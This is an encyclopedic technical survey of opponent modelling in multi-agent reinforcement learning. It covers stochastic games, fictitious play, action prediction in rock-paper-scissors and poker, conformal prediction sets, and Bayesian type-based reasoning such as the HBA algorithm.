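# Opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning: predicting actions, inferring motives and identifying agent types

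## Learning agents and models of other agents

Opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning is the prediction of other agents. A learning agent models the agents that share its environment, based on what it has seen them do, and uses the model to choose its own actions. Researchers study opponent modelling in computer poker, automated negotiation, robot soccer and self-driving cars, and their methods differ considerably in what they try to predict.

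In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) use a small setting in which two agents forage on an 11 by 11 grid with walls and a few pieces of food. At each step, both agents move one cell north, south, east or west. An agent that steps onto food earns one point, or half a point if the other agent steps onto it at the same time. Neither can see past a fixed radius or through a wall. Suppose the first agent is four steps from some food and notices the second agent three steps from it. The first agent can earn an easy point by going for the food, unless the second is going there too, in which case the trip wastes its time.

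Knowing the second agent's next step would help the first agent only a little, since one step east fits several destinations. Knowing its habits would help more. If the second agent always takes the nearest food, the first can work out where it is going, provided it knows which food the second can see. If the first agent knew the destination itself, it wouldn't need to know how the second chooses destinations. Petran and Edelkamp build their model around the destination, arguing that in this game where the opponent is going matters more than where it is.

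The field calls the second agent the "opponent", even when the two agents cooperate. The word comes from competitive games such as chess. Early programs for those games followed the minimax principle, which picks the move that does best against a flawless adversary. Researchers then noticed that real players have biases and limited time to think, and that a program that took these limits into account could do better than minimax. The name "opponent modelling" came from that work and stayed in use afterwards, as Albrecht and Stone (2018) explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. Some researchers now prefer "agent modelling", but many keep the old word. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) control one agent and call all the others opponents, although in one of their test games an agent may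 be too weak to collect some items alone. The calculations below do not depend on whether the agents' interests clash, so the usage does little harm.

### The game

The usual formal description of such a setting is the stochastic game, which Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit that paper with the first general dynamic model of a game, meaning one in which the situation itself changes as the players act. A stochastic game consists of:

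- a set of states, where a state s describes everything about the environment that matters at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose simultaneous choices make up a joint action;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and joint action;
- a reward function for each agent, which gives the number that agent receives for a joint action in a state.

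With two agents, a is the action of the modelling agent (the learner whose decisions are at issue) and o is the action of its opponent. T(s, a, o, s′) is the probability that these actions move the game from state s to state s′. In the foraging game, a state lists the two agents' positions and the remaining food. Transitions are deterministic. An agent that walks into a wall stays put, and any other move succeeds. The agents are pure rivals because neither can have food the other has eaten. If both instead get a point whenever either one eats, they become partners, even though the grid and transitions are unchanged.

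A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, which is the record of what has happened so far. Some policies use only the current state. Others also depend on earlier events; tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other player's last action. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards over time, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

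Fog and walls make the environment partially observable. Each agent receives observations that reveal only part of the state, and its history contains only those observations. A single observation is rarely enough to act on, and Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) report in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies that use the whole observation history do better in such environments than policies that use only the latest observation. For opponent modelling, the opponent's actions may be hidden as well as its position. The modelling agent then has to infer those actions from changes in the scene, as a soccer player infers a pass from the ball's new direction. It also may not know what the opponent could see when it acted.

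A best response to an opponent's policy π is any policy that gives the modelling agent the highest expected return against π. For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then scores an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round, while rock scores 0 and scissors −0.25, so the best response is to play paper every time.

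A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. Shapley proved that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Fink later extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

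An agent that knows an equilibrium may still need a model of the other agent, for reasons that differ between rivals and partners. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. This policy averages exactly 0 against every opponent, including one that favours rock, against which always playing paper would average 0.25 a round. The equilibrium policy can't be exploited, though, while an agent that always plays paper loses every round once its opponent switches to scissors. With partners, an agent may have to choose between equilibria. If two agents must lift the same item and there are two items, "both go left" and "both go right" are equilibria of equal value, so an agent still has to guess which one its partner has in mind.

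### Learning, and when the opponent drops out of the problem

An agent in reinforcement learning typically starts without knowing the transition function or the rewards. It tries actions, sees what follows and adjusts. Many algorithms do this through Q-values: Q(s, a) estimates the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The algorithm called Q-learning corrects the estimate after every step,

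Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent landed in, the maximum runs over its next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. In games with too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values, and the method becomes a deep Q-network.

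No term in that update refers to another agent. Sometimes none needs to. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the condition. Suppose the opponent has a fixed policy π(o | s), the probability that it plays o in state s. Then the modelling agent can average over the opponent's actions and obtain an ordinary single-agent transition function:

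T(s, a, s′) = Σₒ π(o | s) T(s, a, o, s′).

When rewards depend only on the state and the two actions, they average in the same way: R(s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) R(s, a, o). If the opponent stands beside some food and steps onto it with probability 0.7, the modelling agent faces a world in which that food vanishes with probability 0.7. It should behave as it would if the food rotted with the same probability. Q-learning can find a best response here without representing the opponent.

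This argument requires a fixed policy, meaning one that stays the same over time and depends only on the state s that the modelling agent uses. Tit-for-tat never changes, but it breaks the formula because its next action depends on the previous round. Adding the previous round to the state easily solves this. The problem is much harder to solve when the opponent's choice depends on something the modelling agent cannot see.

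He et al. tested deep Q-networks against an opponent that does not learn. Two players contest a ball on a 6 by 9 grid, and the opponent follows hand-written rules in one of two modes, attacking or purely defensive, which it picks at random before each game. A network that treated the opponent as part of the world averaged a reward of 0.811 per game against the attacking mode, compared with 0.897 for a network trained against that mode alone. Against the defensive mode the difference was negligible, at 0.498 compared with 0.504. Training against both modes therefore lowered the reward somewhat, but it was much safer than specialising on the wrong mode, since the network trained only against the defensive mode scored −0.272 against the attacking one.

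The loss arises because the policy is averaged over many games and does not suit the opponent in any particular one. An opponent that has attacked for ten steps will attack on the eleventh, but a learner that sees only the current positions cannot use this. When He and colleagues added a second input summarising the opponent's moves so far, the reward against attackers rose to 0.875, which suggests that missing information about the opponent accounted for most of the gap.

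Following established practice in opponent modelling research, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues draw each opponent from a fixed set of unchanging policies, using one set for training and another for testing. The two sets may overlap. An opponent whose policy was absent from training is called "unseen", and is a harder test of a model than a familiar opponent.

Learning is harder when opponents change their policies. Papoudakis and colleagues describe two learners playing repeated rock-paper-scissors. The first leans towards paper, so the second learns to favour scissors, so the first changes its policy in turn, and this cycle may never end. The first agent's environment seems to keep changing because the averaged T and R depend on the opponent's policy. Such change, caused by other agents changing their policies, is called non-stationarity. It undermines Q-learning because the estimates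 blend experience from all the opponent's past policies, including some it no longer uses, so a value that was once correct may now have the wrong sign. Opponents that are not learning algorithms can also change their behaviour. He and colleagues point to players who disguise their strategy early on, or who turn cautious once they are ahead.

Agents can respond to non-stationarity by predicting how others will behave. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a paper on repeated negotiation between language models, observes that many successful multi-agent algorithms add this prediction task to deal with non-stationarity. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that notices its opponent has switched from paper to scissors can switch to rock without waiting for its old Q-values to change. But a model helps only to the extent that it tracks changes in the opponent's behaviour,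 and Albrecht and Stone note that early methods assumed this behaviour was fixed. Independent learners, which ignore the problem and treat other agents as part of the environment, also do better than theory would suggest. They are still a standard baseline and are often competitive.

### What a model of another agent is

Albrecht and Stone give the general definition. A model is a function that takes some part of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction of some property of the other agent. Everything particular about a method lies in which part of the history goes in, which property comes out (the prediction target), and how the designer or the learning algorithm fills in the function between them. The main targets are these:

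- **Next action:** the model gives a probability for each move the opponent could make now, as fictitious play did in 1951 by counting past moves.
- **Type:** the model gives a probability for each of several complete hypotheses about how the opponent behaves, an idea that goes back to John Harsanyi's work in game theory.
- **Goal:** the model picks out the outcome the opponent is trying to reach, such as one piece of food.
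- **Reward function:** the model estimates how much the opponent values each state or action, which covers trade-offs that a single goal leaves out.
- **Observations and beliefs:** the model estimates what the opponent can see or takes to be true.
- **Future state:** the model forecasts the situation some steps ahead, after both agents have acted.
- **The modelling agent's own future reward:** the model keeps only what bears on how well the modelling agent will do.

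Many recent systems also produce an embedding, a short vector of numbers that summarises the opponent. An embedding is more a way to represent the properties above than another property to predict. Designers commonly train it so that a second network can recover one or more of those properties from it.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue, using rock-paper-scissors and chess as examples, that no single prediction target suits every game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent mainly needs to predict the opponent's next action, and forecasting future states adds little because no board carries over between rounds. In chess, predicting the next move helps, but strong play depends on anticipating positions further ahead.

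Several of these properties are hidden, and the modelling agent has to work back to them from behaviour. The basic tool is Bayes' rule. Let k stand for a hypothesis about the opponent, h for the history so far and o for the action the opponent has just taken. Then

P(k | h, o) = P(o | h, k) P(k | h) / Σⱼ P(o | h, j) P(j | h).

To update its beliefs, the first agent multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the grid example, suppose the second agent is heading for either the eastern food or the northern food, and the first agent thinks the two equally likely. An agent heading for the eastern food steps east with probability 0.8, and an agent heading for the northern food does so with probability 0.2. After one step east, the probability of the eastern food is 0.8.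 After a second, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If a wall forces both routes to begin with the same two steps east, both hypotheses assign those steps the same probability, so the probability of the eastern food stays at 0.5.

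## Predicting an opponent's actions

Policy reconstruction predicts an opponent's next action by fitting a model to the opponent's observed behaviour. The model gives a probability for each action the opponent could take. Albrecht and Stone name two design questions for such methods: which parts of the history the model should use, and how it should turn them into probabilities.

Fictitious play is a simple method for predicting an opponent's actions and choosing a response. George Brown described it in 1949 and published it in 1951 as a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the other's policy and plays a best response to them. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. The best response is paper, which scores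 an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a round if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

Because every past round counts equally, the estimate moves more slowly as the match goes on. If those percentages come from 100 rounds and the opponent then switches to scissors for good, the player keeps choosing paper and loses the next 20 rounds before its counts stop favouring paper.

Brown hoped that two fictitious players would end up at an equilibrium. As Berger (2005) recounts in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but in 1964 Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which they never settle. Convergence can also depend on when the players update their counts. Brown had them update in turn, while nearly all later work has them update at the same moment. If two partners who must choose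 the same side start on opposite sides and update together, each switches to where the other was, and they miss again. Berger proved that updating in turn always leads to an equilibrium in a large class of games that includes this one.

### Choosing what to condition on

Suppose the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. Its frequencies approach a third each, and against those frequencies every action earns 0 on average. Fictitious play does slightly worse because of how the counts change within each cycle. They are equal at the start, then the opponent plays rock, which puts rock ahead. The player responds with paper for the next two rounds, drawing against paper and then losing to scissors.

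An agent avoids this problem if it keeps separate counts of what the opponent plays after each previous move. Paper has always followed rock, so the agent plays scissors after the opponent plays rock. Once the agent has seen each of the three transitions, it wins every round.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) include this opponent, under the name ROTATEBOT, in the benchmark they present in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The benchmark has 43 programs, most of them entries to two competitions held in the early 2000s, and its matches last 1,000 rounds. Other programs require different conditioning. COPYBOT plays whatever beats the other player's last move, so an agent that models it has to condition on its own last move. FREQBOT2 plays whatever beats the other player's most frequent move, which depends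 on the whole match and may not be apparent from the last few rounds.

Conditioning on the full history would cover all these cases, but the agent would never have enough data. If each past observation can take m values and the model uses the last n observations, it needs up to mⁿ separate distributions. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so ten rounds of memory give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different histories. Almost none of them would occur twice in a match of 1,000 rounds.

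Several methods automatically choose which part of the history to base predictions on. Albrecht and Stone describe one by Jensen and colleagues that keeps action frequencies for every subset of the last n elements of the history. It predicts with the subset whose distribution has the lowest entropy, meaning the one closest to putting all its probability on a single action. It discards subsets whose entropy is too high, because the number of subsets would otherwise grow too quickly. Chakraborty and Stone instead compare conditioning on the last n observations, the last n − 1 and so on, and use the shortest memory whose predictions stay close to those of the longest.

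The winners of the two competitions avoided the choice by running many predictors side by side. IOCAINEBOT, which won the first, combined overall frequencies with history matching at six different lengths, derived several strategies from each prediction and played whichever strategy would have done best so far. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026), a language model wrote rock-paper-scissors programs, and the best one had much the same design. It runs 32 predictors and weights their votes by the fifth power of their scores, so a predictor with twice the score gets 32 times the weight. It won by an average of 238 points per match against the 43 programs, which would have placed it between second and third among them.

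An opponent model can also condition its predictions on what the modelling agent is about to do. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) trains a network that takes the state, a candidate action for the agent and a summary of the other player, and outputs a distribution over that player's actions. Game theorists call such a prediction a conjecture. The agent can use it to compare the predicted responses to its different options, which it could not do with a single forecast of the other player's behaviour. The training loss penalises both wrong predictions and sudden changes in the summary.

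### Predicting in situations the model has not met

A table of counts gives no prediction for a history it has never recorded. Case-based methods instead predict from similar situations. In robot soccer, a case might consist of the positions of the ball and players, together with the opponent's action. For a new position, the model finds the most similar stored cases and combines their actions, sometimes giving recent ones more weight. The prediction depends heavily on the similarity measure, because two positions may look alike but differ in the one respect that matters to the opponent's choice.

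A finite automaton is more compact. It consists of states, each with an assigned action, and rules for moving between them. Modelling the cycling opponent takes only three states. Carmel and Markovitch showed how to learn such a model from play. Whenever the opponent's action contradicts the automaton, their method revises it, looking for the smallest automaton consistent with all observations. This search is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The automaton is also deterministic, so an opponent that randomises or makes mistakes will keep contradicting it. Later researchers therefore used probabilistic automata.

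The model that predicts an opponent's actions is now usually a neural network, which takes all or part of the history as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(o | h), where o is the action the opponent took and h is the input history. The loss is 0.22 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Averaged over many steps, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Some systems use this loss mainly to train embeddings.

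Lanctot and colleagues trained one recurrent network per program to predict its next move from the last 20 rounds. Guessing gets a third of moves right. For the competition entrants, accuracy ranged from 48 per cent to 94 per cent, so all of them had habits that a network could learn. They then trained a single network on games among 30 of the programs, without labelling which program was which. It predicted 69.1 per cent of moves in games among those 30 and 55.7 per cent in games among the 13 programs left out of training, so habits carry over between programs to some extent. Accuracy fell by less than two points when only the other player was new, which means that most of the drop came from the predicted program being unfamiliar.

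Predicting moves in recorded games is also easier than winning, because a live opponent is making predictions too. Hennes and colleagues gave Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, a text record of the match so far and had it continue the record. They then played the best response to the move it predicted for the opponent. Without training on the task, Gemma beat ROTATEBOT by 997.5 points out of 1,000. It lost by 36 points to IOCAINEBOT, by 29 to GREENBERG, which won the second competition, and by 21 to MARKOVBAILS, the entrant whose moves the recurrent network had predicted 48 per cent of the time. That network had been trained on many of MARKOVBAILS's games, whereas Gemma had only the record of the current match.

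### Starting from an equilibrium in poker

The shortage of data is much worse in poker. A player acts on an information set, which consists of its own cards, the public cards and the betting so far, and a complete model needs an action distribution for every information set. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states, but a match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands.

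In *Bayes' Bluff* (2012, first presented in 2005), Southey, Bowling and colleagues put a Dirichlet distribution on each information set. This is a probability distribution over possible action distributions, and its parameters work like counts of imaginary earlier observations. With one imaginary observation each of a fold, a call and a raise, two real raises give an estimated raising probability of 3/5, where raw frequencies would give 1. When a hand ends in a fold, the modelling agent never learns what the opponent held, so it cannot tell which information set the opponent's action belongs to. The authors handle this by summing over every hand the opponent could have had. They also assume that the opponent's policy never changes, which they call unrealistic.

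The imaginary counts need not be uniform. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, take them from an approximate equilibrium computed before the match. For each public situation, meaning a sequence of actions that both players have seen, the estimated probability of action o is

P(o) = [N p\*(o) + c(o)] / [N + C],

where p\*(o) is the equilibrium probability of o, c(o) is how often the opponent has chosen o there, C is the total number of observations there, and N sets the weight of the equilibrium. They used N = 5. If the equilibrium raises half the time and the opponent has raised 3 times out of 10, the estimate is (2.5 + 3)/15, or about 0.37. With 30 raises out of 100 it is 0.31, and with no observations it stays at 0.5.

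The observed raising frequency does not show which cards the opponent raises with. The algorithm assumes that an opponent who raises less often than the equilibrium strategy has dropped its weakest raising hands, so it removes those hands from the model until the model's raising frequency matches the observed one. This assumption is cautious and often sensible. But the method never uses the cards that opponents reveal, so observing more hands will not correct the assumption where it is wrong.

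In the experiments, the program played its equilibrium policy for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match, then a best response to the model, which it updated every 50 hands. It won more against all seven opponents than the equilibrium policy did alone. Against a program that always raises, it won 1.39 small bets per hand, compared with 0.79 for the equilibrium policy. Against Tommybot, an entrant in the 2009 computer poker competition, it won 1.05, compared with 0.55. Ganzfried and Sandholm had picked the worst performers from the competitions, expecting modelling to help most there, so the results provide little evidence about strong opponents. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, still judged the effectiveness of such methods in games with hidden information to be "quite limited".

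Hand 1,006 of the match against the always-raising program, just after the switch to modelling, shows how the model fails. After heavy betting, the modelling program reached the last round with a very weak hand. The equilibrium policy it had been following seldom raises repeatedly at that point, so it had little data on how the opponent responds. The model therefore assumed that the opponent would follow the equilibrium and fold weak hands to a raise. The program bluffed, the opponent raised again as it always did, and the program lost a lot of money. The model estimates each situation separately, so a thousand hands of constant raising had not improved its prediction for this one. The program's win rate dropped for several hundred hands before recovering. The modelling agent's own policy determines which situations it collects data on, and playing a best response tends to lead it into situations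 where it has no data.

### Hidden actions, changing policies and changed surroundings

All these methods require data on the opponent's actions. When those actions are hidden, a designer can train a second model to infer them. In robot soccer, Ledezma and colleagues trained one classifier to infer a player's last action from two consecutive states of the field, and another to predict the next action using the inferred actions. Errors in the inferred actions then affect the predictions.

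Another solution is to reveal the opponent's actions only during training. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) applies this to computer network defence, where the defender sees alerts but not the attacker's moves. Some attackers withdraw when they trip a decoy machine and others continue, so the alerts over several steps give information about who is attacking. A recurrent model uses the defender's recent observations and actions to predict the attacker's next action and target. During training, a testbed supplies the true action and target for the cross-entropy loss. Once deployed, the model needs only the defender's own observations and actions. This method requires a testbed whose attackers behave like real ones.

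It is harder to collect enough data when the opponent is learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the history doesn't come from a single stable policy in this case. A common remedy is to discount old observations, as Billings and colleagues did in poker. But if each observation loses a tenth of its weight per round, the model never has the equivalent of more than ten observations, which is too few for detailed conditioning. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the learner instead fits models of the other agents from public observations, freezes them, trains its own policy against them for a number of steps, and then refits them. The modelled opponents stay fixed during each training phase, although the models may be out of date by the end of it.

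A change in the environment can also make predictions wrong, even if the opponent has not changed. Suppose an agent in the foraging game has learned that its opponent steps east from a certain square 80 per cent of the time, because food usually lies to the east. If the food now appears in the north, the frequency is wrong, and the counts don't show why the opponent went east. Albrecht and Stone point out that observed actions are hard to extend to new situations without knowing the agent's preferences. A network trained on many layouts may learn to predict steps towards food wherever it lies, but its training data must vary in the right ways. Goal inference tries to recover the reason for the opponent's actions directly.

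### Predicting many steps ahead

Yu and colleagues' 2024 method, OMG, predicts future states. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues considered next-action prediction short-sighted. An agent can use an action model to look further ahead by repeatedly predicting an action and working out the state that follows. After a wrong prediction, however, the next one starts from a state that the real game would not have reached. If each prediction independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only 35 per cent.

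Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, put a bound on the damage. Their agent trains partly on simulated play, using a learned model of the environment and one of each opponent. For simulations of k steps, the gap between the return the agent expects and the return it really gets is at most

2 r_max [ k ε_m + (k + 1) Σⱼ εⱼ + … ],

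where r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the error of the environment model and εⱼ the error of the model of opponent j. Each error is a total variation distance, the most by which the predicted and true probabilities of any event can differ. The omitted terms arise because the agents' policies have changed since they collected the data, and they shrink as k grows. Longer simulations therefore reduce one source of error while the opponent models add another in proportion to their length.

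A single badly predicted opponent can dominate the total prediction error, so Zhang and colleagues limit how many steps each opponent's model runs. The best-predicted opponent's model runs for all k steps, and a model with four times its error runs for a quarter as many. With k = 10, the first runs for ten steps and the second for two, after rounding down. For the remaining steps, the agent sends the simulated state to the real opponent and requests its action. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, this scheme drifted less from real play than using the models throughout, and it matched the performance of always querying the real agents while making fewer requests. The scheme suits partners that train together, since a rival would have no reason to answer the requests.

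### Sets of likely actions

Predictions of an opponent's actions are often wrong, so an agent may do better if it also knows how reliable each prediction is. *CAMMARL* (Gupta, Nath and Kahou, 2023) predicts a set of actions that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. It uses conformal prediction, a general technique for turning a classifier's scores into such sets. The classifier gives each of the opponent's actions a probability, and the method adds actions to the set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a threshold calibrated on data where the true action is known. If north has probability 0.6, east 0.3, south 0.07 and west 0.03, a threshold of 0.85 gives the set {north, east}. The set has one action when the classifier gives that action a high enough probability, and it grows as the probabilities become more even. The agent receives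 the set as an extra input to its policy.

Gupta and colleagues compared this with an ordinary cross-entropy predictor that read the same observations. The sets led to higher returns in a cooperative foraging game, but the two methods did about equally well in a simpler navigation task. In the navigation task, giving the agent the classifier's raw probabilities worked less well than giving it the sets. Since the sets are computed from those probabilities, they may help because they are easier to learn from. The classifier must read the other agent's own observations, which a rival would not share.

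The 95 per cent figure also depends on the opponent behaving as it did in the calibration data, but it may behave differently when the agent is more cautious. The standard way to use a prediction set is to choose the action whose worst outcome across the set is least bad, which *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves optimal for a risk-averse agent. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) tested this kind of caution in simulations where two agents had to move around each other. When the sets were calibrated only once, on 1,000 recorded trajectories, the agents reached a deadlock in one scenario, and the cautious agent strayed far from its path in another. Recalibrating repeatedly as the agents' behaviour changed kept the miss rate within the 15 per cent target and brought the paths close to those the agents took without prediction sets.

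## Reasoning over possible agent types

In type-based reasoning, an agent starts with several complete models of how an opponent might behave, known as types, and only has to find out which one fits. This can take far fewer observations than building a model from scratch, which may take hundreds before the model is useful. For example, if an agent playing rock-paper-scissors knows that its opponent is either ROTATEBOT or COPYBOT, it can identify the opponent from a single round in which the two would play differently.

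### What a type contains

John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games whose players lack information about one another. At an auction, for example, each bidder knows how much they want the painting but not how much the others do. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out that Harsanyi's types determine both a player's payoffs and the player's strategy. Harsanyi also assumed that every player knows which types are possible and how likely each one is. Theorists can then treat the game as if chance assigned each player a type at the start.

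In AI research, a "type" is usually only a behaviour, meaning a policy in the form of a black-box program. Suppose two people play tit-for-tat, one because they think it fair and the other because they fear retaliation. They are different types in Harsanyi's sense but the same type in the AI sense.

A black box can contain any behaviour, including a learning algorithm, and its designer doesn't need a theory of what the opponent wants. It can also predict actions after histories the modelling agent has never seen, which a table of action counts can't do. But it only covers the game it was written for. If the payoffs changed, the fair player and the fearful player might start to behave differently, and the black box wouldn't predict this.

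### From types to actions

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) adds types to the stochastic game. In the resulting stochastic Bayesian game, each agent has a set of possible types, and its rewards and policy depend on its type. At each step, a random draw assigns the types, and each agent learns only its own. The agents then act and receive rewards, and the game moves to the next state. Repeating the draw at every step allows for opponents that change their behaviour partway through a game. If the draw always gives the same result, each agent has one fixed type.

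The modelling agent knows the rules of the game but not the other agents' types or the probabilities behind the draw. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), replaces the missing information with guesses that it improves during play:

1. A designer gives the agent a set of hypothesised types. Experts can write these by hand, and programs can generate them from the rules of the game or learn them from records of earlier play.
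2. The agent gives each type θ a prior probability P(θ).
3. After each step, the agent computes a posterior probability for each type, P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) Π π(o_τ | h_τ, θ). Here o_τ is the opponent's action at step τ, h_τ is the history before that action, and the product runs over all steps so far. The agent rescales the results to sum to one.
4. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected return, weighting each type by its posterior probability.

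The last step uses two equations that refer to each other:

E(a | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) Σₒ π(o | h, θ) Q(h, a, o)

Q(h, a, o) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, o, s′) [ r + γ max E(a′ | h′) ]

E(a | h) is the expected return from action a after history h. Q is the expected return once the opponent's action o is also known, and h′ is the history extended by the two actions and the new state s′. The reward r and the maximum work as in Q-learning.

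Calculating the expected return exactly means considering every possible sequence of actions. If two players each have two actions, looking ten rounds ahead involves 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. For larger games, programs usually estimate the expected return by sampling. They pick a type at random according to the posterior, simulate the game against it, and average the returns over many simulations.

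### Probing the opponent

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the modelling agent considers three opponent types equally likely: tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the modelling agent's last move; always cooperate; and always defect. Each type plays the opposite of its prescribed move 10 per cent of the time.

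Both players cooperate for three rounds. In round 4 the agent defects while the opponent cooperates, and in round 5 the opponent defects. The posterior changes as follows:

| | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After round 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.07% |
| After round 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.01% |
| After round 5 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% |

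Three rounds of cooperation nearly rule out always-defect, which would produce them with a probability of only 0.1³. They don't separate the other two types, which would each produce them with probability 0.9³. A hundred more rounds of mutual cooperation wouldn't separate them either, because tit-for-tat behaves like always-cooperate when its opponent cooperates. But in round 5 tit-for-tat intends to retaliate, so it defects with probability 0.9, while always-cooperate defects only by mistake, with probability 0.1.

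The defection in round 4 is a probe, an action that makes the opponent's reply informative. A probe's worth depends on how the agent can use that reply. Suppose ten rounds remain after round 3, and ignore the tiny probability of always defect. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 2.7 per round, or 27 in total. Defecting throughout earns 46 against always cooperate and 17.2 against tit-for-tat, an average of 31.6. A third plan is to defect once, cooperate once while observing the reply, and then spend the remaining eight rounds defecting if the opponent cooperated or cooperating if it defected. This plan averages 34.2, including the one time in ten that the opponent's mistake misleads the agent. The value of information is the extra return an agent can expect from acting on what it learns.

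The version of HBA in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* can find such plans without a separate rule for exploration, because it updates the posterior along each future it considers. The planner can therefore account for the extra evidence it will have after round 5. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original version kept the posterior fixed during planning, so it gave no value to gaining information.

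The agent must also plan far enough ahead. An agent that considers only the current round always defects, since defecting brings a higher reward whatever the opponent does. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of an opponent that cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in the past four rounds. An agent that knows this type but looks only three rounds ahead will still defect, although cooperating brings a higher reward in the long run.

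Probing is also riskier with some opponents. If the opponent never cooperates again after one defection, the probe could end cooperation for the rest of the game. The planner can account for this risk only if someone has included that type in its set of hypotheses.

### When the beliefs become correct

The main theoretical result about this kind of learning comes from economics. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players in an infinitely repeated game who each start with beliefs about the others' strategies, update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and play a best response to them. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that each player's beliefs must give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. Their earlier working paper used the simpler condition that beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that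 each player gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

Under absolute continuity, the players' predictions eventually become accurate. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which

(1 − ε) P_believed ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) P_believed

for every continuation of the game that can really occur. It follows that play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Economists disagreed about how much this explains. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof that clarified the role of absolute continuity, which amounts to the players agreeing from the start on what is possible. They concluded that the proof cast doubt on the theorem's relevance. However, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (1995) shows that absolute continuity does not exclude any observable behaviour that is consistent with Nash equilibrium in the long run. The condition can be hard to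 meet when players model each other, since in some games they cannot all predict correctly and play optimally.

A single modelling agent needs only the part about prediction, which Albrecht and colleagues extended to stochastic Bayesian games. HBA's predictions eventually become correct if the opponent has a fixed type, that type is in the hypothesised set, and every type in the set has a positive prior. The opponent doesn't need to be rational or hold beliefs of its own.

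An agent can predict correctly without identifying the other agent's type. In the prisoner's dilemma example, an agent that always cooperates will correctly predict cooperation 90 per cent of the time but never learn whether it faces tit-for-tat. The theorem concerns what will happen given how the agent actually plays. To probe the other agent, it also needs to know what would happen if it played differently.

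### Opponents that switch types

The product in HBA's posterior suits an opponent with one fixed type. It doesn't suit an opponent that switches at random between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once the opponent has played both actions, each type has given probability zero to one of them, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined.

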